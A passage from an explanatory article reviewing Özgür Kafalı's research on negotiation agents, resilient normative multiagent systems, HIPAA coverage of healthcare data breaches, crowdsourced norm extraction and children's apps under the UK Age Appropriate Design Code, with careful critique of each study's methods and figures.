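Aydoğan and colleagues tested the agent on 16 computer science students, who played the agency and had five minutes for each negotiation. Seven had the hard task of winning access without restrictions. The other nine could settle for access by one officer in a national security case. Each student also negotiated against a simpler agent that conceded one step at a time, regardless of how much time was left.

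The main measure was the average of the two sides' outcome scores, on a scale from 0 to 1. Negotiations with Nova scored 0.50 in both tasks, against 0.28 with the simpler agent in the hard task and 0.33 in the easier one. Neither difference was significant at the usual 5% level (p = 0.08 and 0.09). The gap arose partly because three students in each group failed to reach any agreement with the simpler agent. Negotiations with Nova also took fewer rounds (8.71 against 11 in the hard task and 8.56 against 9.78 in the easier one), but these differences were not significant either.

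Students in the easier task rated their agreements with Nova significantly higher than those with the simpler agent, at 7.78 against 4.56 out of 10. They also found Nova significantly more collaborative. In the hard task, students rated Nova only slightly higher than the simpler agent for making sense, at 4.86 against 4.71 out of 7. All students were instructed to face Nova first, so the order may have affected the ratings.

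The results are promising for such a small study, but the students' goals came from an instruction sheet. Real officials answer to superiors and courts, and an agency that dislikes the hospital's offer may be able to seek a court order instead of making a concession.

### Recovery after a failure

Kafalı's later work with Singh deals with what happens after a failure. *A Normative Approach for Resilient Multiagent Systems* (Mahala, Kafalı and colleagues, 2023) combines a social layer of norms with a technical layer of the actions that agents carry out, and allows for agents that violate norms. In the abstract, Mahala and colleagues call a system resilient if it can recover sufficiently from a failure within a sufficiently short time.

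Mahala and colleagues' framework, ReNo, takes a specification and its requirements and calculates probabilistic and time-based guarantees that the system will meet the requirements or recover if it fails to. It also includes guidelines for revising a specification that falls short. They demonstrate it on a manufacturing scenario with competing public, industrial and environmental requirements.

This is a more realistic aim than Revani's pass-or-fail check. In the hospital example, a doctor who never logs out breaks the requirement, and the check ends there. A resilience requirement could instead concern the chance that somebody closes the session within ten minutes. Calculating that chance would require observing how often doctors in a hospital forget to log out and how quickly their colleagues notice.

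## Studies of patients, data breaches and children's apps

Before he began to model hospital rules, Kafalı worked on the diabetes project at Royal Holloway, where he and his colleagues tried to recognise patients' everyday activities from smartphone data. Exercise and meals both affect blood sugar, so a phone that could tell when patients were walking or eating might spare them from keeping a diary. The University of Kent lists a 2015 conference paper and a 2016 journal article on this work, both written with Mitja Luštrek, Božidara Cvetković and others. With Alfonso Romero and Stathis, Kafalı also tried to recognise activities using the event calculus, the family of logic he had used to trace late deliveries. A phone can't detect what patients do when they aren't carrying it, and even perfect recognition would not show whether they managed their diabetes any better.

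### Comparing HIPAA with reported breaches

In Raleigh, Kafalı turned to records of healthcare data breaches. In one case from 2010, an organisation disclosed patients' records by disposing of photocopiers without erasing their hard drives, although HIPAA has a clause on the disposal of electronic media. In *How Good is a Security Policy against Real Breaches?*, Kafalı, Jones and colleagues (2017) set out to measure how far HIPAA's clauses cover actual breaches.

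The 1,577 reports came from the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which lists breaches of unsecured health information that affect 500 or more people. The researchers drew a random sample of 40, roughly in proportion to HHS's categories, and left out the reports that HHS had not classified.

In the HIPAA study, the researchers treated every breach as a broken norm. Kafalı, Singh and Williams had done the same in *Nane* (2016), which uses norms to identify misuse cases, or descriptions of how people might misuse a system. Analysts normally write down the rules first and then look for ways to break them. The researchers instead started from breaches that had already happened, so they had to translate only the clauses relevant to those breaches.

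Two undergraduates independently wrote a norm for each breach and for the HIPAA clause closest to it, then settled their differences. In the photocopier case, the organisation's staff had broken this commitment:

C(healthcare worker, covered entity, media disposal, erase media)

A covered entity is an organisation that HIPAA binds, such as a hospital.

#### How coverage works

To compare a clause with a breach, the researchers built an ontology of 104 concepts from the breach reports. It is a tree, with general concepts above more specific ones. The similarity of two concepts is:

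1 / (1 + number of steps between them) × similarity of their shared properties

The second factor applies the same kind of calculation to properties such as who employs a worker or who carries out an action. The similarity of two norms is the average over their four parts. Kafalı and his coauthors give an example with two prohibitions:

| Part | First norm | Second norm | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
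| Subject | Physician | Healthcare worker | 0.17 |
| Object | Hospital | Covered entity | 0.50 |
| Condition | No emergency | Always | 0.001 |
| Result | Share information with family | Share information with an outsider | 0.10 |
| Average | | | 0.19 |

The physician and the healthcare worker are two steps apart, which gives a third. Their employers are one step apart, which halves it. An average of 0.19 seems low for two rules against sharing patients' information. Part of the reason is that the tree appears to treat physicians and healthcare workers as separate kinds of employee, although physicians are healthcare workers.

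The averaging has two exceptions. A pair of norms of different types scores 0.001, however similar their parts are. If the clause logically covers the breach, for example by prohibiting at least as much in at least as many situations, the condition and result count as perfect matches. The printed formula for this second case divides by two instead of four, which would give a perfect match 1.5, but the paper's worked example has the correct score of 1. Coverage is the average score across all the breaches.

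The rule about types can determine a score. In 2014, a contractor whose wife worked for a covered entity looked at patients' records without authorisation and disclosed information from them. The students wrote HIPAA's clause on subcontractors as a prohibition that covers this, so the pair scored 1. In 2015, an employee emailed a questionnaire to patients without hiding their names from one another. The students wrote this breach as a broken commitment to use blind copy and matched it with a clause that authorises disclosure to the patient concerned. The pair scored 0.001 because a commitment and an authorisation are different types. If the students had written the breach as a broken prohibition on disclosing names and matched it with a prohibition, the score could have been close to 1.

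#### Accidental and malicious misuse

Overall coverage was 65%, with large differences between categories:

| HHS category | All reports | Sample | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft | 642 | 15 | 87% |
| Unauthorised access or disclosure | 338 | 10 | 32% |
| Hacking | 191 | 7 | 78% |
| Loss | 129 | 5 | 40% |
| Improper disposal | 58 | 3 | 83% |
| Unclassified | 219 | 0 | – |

The authors class hacking and theft as malicious and the other three categories as accidental. Weighted by number of cases, the table's figures give about 84% coverage for malicious misuse and 43% for accidental misuse. The authors call HIPAA's gaps on accidents "significantly larger" but report no statistical test. The results of the norms matched least well, at 0.57, so the authors infer that HIPAA has gaps in stating what people should do or avoid.

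Theft has the best coverage but also the most reports, so the main problem with theft is probably not a missing rule. Kafalı and colleagues accept that wider coverage would not necessarily prevent more breaches, and they left validation of the measure to later work.

Of the 1,530 reports that had a category or a usable description, they classified 669 (44%) as accidental and 861 (56%) as malicious. They conclude that regulating how people deal with one another is as important as building secure software.

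The split between malicious and accidental misuse depends heavily on how theft is classified. The paper first defines malicious misuse as attacks by outsiders, and groups attacks by insiders with human error as accidental misuse. It then describes theft as the work of employees, but counts all 642 cases as malicious. Under the first definition, those cases would count as accidental, raising the accidental share to 86%.

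The reports also leave out breaches that nobody noticed or reported, and those too small for HHS to publish. They can't show how many breaches HIPAA has prevented, since prevented breaches leave no record. Because the researchers looked for distinct cases among many similar reports, the 65% coverage figure may not apply to a typical breach.

In April 2017, Kafalı and Singh wrote *Improving Cybersecurity*, a guest editors' introduction on user accountability and sociotechnical systems for IEEE's *Computing Now*.

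### Asking crowd workers to read breach reports

Writing norms by hand is slow, and trained experts are expensive. In *Çorba* (Turkish for "soup", after the mixture of documents involved), Guo, Kafalı and colleagues (2019) tried paying members of the public instead. They recruited 80 workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Of these, 38 took part in a pilot and 42 in the final study. Each worker received five breach reports from a set of 38.

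The workers answered ordinary questions about what would have prevented the breach, who should have done it, in what circumstances, and whom the breach affected. These answers correspond to the result, subject, condition and object of a norm, so the workers did not need to know what a norm was. They also rated how relevant five HIPAA clauses were to each report, and answered similar questions about the clause the researchers considered closest.

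In one report, a pharmacy resident lost an unencrypted drive with information on 586 babies. One worker wrote that the resident should have protected the drive better, including by encrypting it. Two suggested training, and another answered "good" to every question. From the usable answers, the researchers wrote two norms, neither of which included encryption, the most specific suggestion. One committed employees to safeguarding portable devices, and the other committed the hospital to training employees.

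Two of the authors marked the answers on a scale from 0 to 1. The averages for the main questions about the breaches were:

| Question | Pilot | Final study |
|---|---|---|
| What would have prevented the breach? | 0.65 | 0.82 |
| Who should have done it? | 0.77 | 0.89 |
| In what circumstances? | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| Whom did the breach affect? | 0.74 | 0.93 |

After the pilot, Guo and colleagues made the questions more specific. For example, they told workers to begin an action with a verb and a condition with "when" or "if". They credit the new wording for the improvement, and it probably helped. But they also raised the maximum bonus from $2 to $3, rejected more workers for careless answers, and used only workers with a good record on the site. The average rose from 0.71 to 0.81 even among workers with a good record, but the study can't separate the effect of the wording from that of the higher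 bonus or the stricter checks.

Experience with legal text made no significant difference. Workers without it scored 0.83 on average, compared with 0.80 for those who had it. The job took an average of 69 minutes in the final study, longer than the researchers had planned. Workers received a base payment of $3 plus the bonus.

Workers were much worse at connecting breaches to the law. On a scale from 1 to 4, they rated the clause that the earlier HIPAA study had identified as most relevant 2.7 on average, and randomly chosen clauses 2.3. In a case where employees had used personal email for work, workers preferred a clause on managing security to the clause on workstation use that the earlier study had chosen. No legal expert checked the earlier study's choices. This is also a problem for the 65% figure, because choosing a different clause can change a breach's score.

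The two Çorba studies produced 6,210 answers. The evaluators wrote 60 norms by hand, all from the answers about breach reports. Workers also answered questions about the HIPAA clauses, but the researchers did not turn those answers into norms.

To make the reading easier, Guo and colleagues also took five reports that had produced poor answers and cut sentences that seemed irrelevant, such as statements that the hospital had notified HHS. In the final study, the originals scored 0.74 on average, and the three shortened versions scored 0.77, 0.78 and 0.87. A program trained on the results could identify useful sentences with 76.6% accuracy, which might reduce the amount workers have to read.

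The marks measure whether an answer made sense to the two evaluators, who agreed only moderately before discussing their differences. The marks do not show whether a requirement would have stopped the breach. A report may also omit the real cause, and a worker with only the report cannot find it.

### Children's apps and the UK code

In January 2020, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, published a code of 15 criteria for online services that children are likely to use. At Kent, Kafalı and two co-authors examined whether the code was clear enough for developers to follow, and whether TikTok, the live-streaming service Twitch and YouTube Kids complied with it (Franqueira, Annor and Kafali, 2022, *Age Appropriate Design*).

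The paper appeared in August 2022, but its authors consulted their online sources in June 2020, so it is best read as a record of the services at that time. Companies had until September 2021 to comply with the code.

The researchers found the code clear on privacy notices, default settings, profiling and nudges, which are design features that steer a user's choices. It was less clear on parental controls. It advised services that had them but did not require services to offer them. It also did not specifically address the promotion of in-game purchases, a concern that the communications regulator Ofcom had raised.

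To assess the services, the authors mainly read privacy policies, terms of service and help pages, and they created accounts to test features where the documents were unclear. They left out the criteria on impact assessments and connected toys. Among their findings were:

| | TikTok | Twitch | YouTube Kids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age check | User enters a date of birth | User enters a date of birth | Parent enters a year of birth and answers a multiplication question |
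| Parental controls | Time limits, restricted mode and a linked parent account | None | Time limits, blocking of videos and control over search |
| Default settings | Accounts are public | Third-party advertising is on | Comments are off |
| Spending | Coins for supporting performers | Gambling-like rewards | Some videos promote toys |

Children could get round several of these protections. If TikTok turned a child away for being under 13, the child could reinstall the app and enter a different date of birth. On YouTube Kids, a child could get past the time limit by solving a primary-school multiplication problem or by closing and reopening the app.

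The paper's summary table lists private messages from strangers on Twitch as blocked by default, but its main text lists the blocking option among the settings that are off. The difference matters for a child's safety. The main text is probably right, because it describes the settings page in detail.

The assessment relies on company documents, so it can't establish what the services did with children's data after collecting it. Franqueira and colleagues also did not observe any children, and they proposed a study with human participants as future work. They did not give any service an overall verdict on compliance, which they say is partly subjective because some of the criteria are unclear.

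Companies have since made many changes. Children and Screens' *UK Age Appropriate Design Code Assessment* (2024) lists 91 changes that it attributes to the code, across six platforms and products including YouTube and TikTok. The count comes from companies' public announcements, so it is better evidence that companies acted than that children are safer, and some of the changes might have happened without the code.

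In 2020, anyone could watch TikTok or Twitch without an account. Ofcom later found that TikTok required an account for most of its content, while people of any age could still watch most Twitch videos without one, including videos labelled as mature.

Age checks have been slower to improve. The European think tank interface tested eight services popular with minors in the EU, including TikTok, Twitch and YouTube. In an undated policy brief, it reports that all eight still relied on users to state their own age when creating an account.

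A separate service for younger children does not necessarily solve the problem. In *When Kids Mode Isn't For Kids*, Figueira, Chamarthi and colleagues (2025) studied TikTok's version for under-13s in the United States. They labelled 485 different videos and judged that 83% were not directed at children. Nine contained inappropriate sexual or profane content. The service also lacked meaningful parental controls. The researchers suggest that bored children may lie about their age to reach the regular version. In a 2024 lawsuit, the US Federal Trade Commission alleged that TikTok knew millions of children were already using it. Since the under-13 version exists only in the United States, these findings don't show what British children see.

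### Artificial intelligence

Kafalı's 2025 workshop paper with Karkee, Botoeva and others, which dblp lists as *Accessing Semistructured Data with KGs and LLMs*, is the only entry in his bibliography with language models in its title. Semistructured data, such as many web pages, has some labels but no fixed table layout. A knowledge graph (KG) stores facts as links between things, such as a medicine and the condition it treats. Large language models (LLMs) are the technology behind chatbots.

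In *Cybersecurity*, a talk in Istanbul, Kafalı (2018) included artificial intelligence in a short glossary alongside norms, accountability and privacy. Judging by his publication list, CV and home page, he has not published a view on AI safety, AI risk, machine ethics or AI governance.
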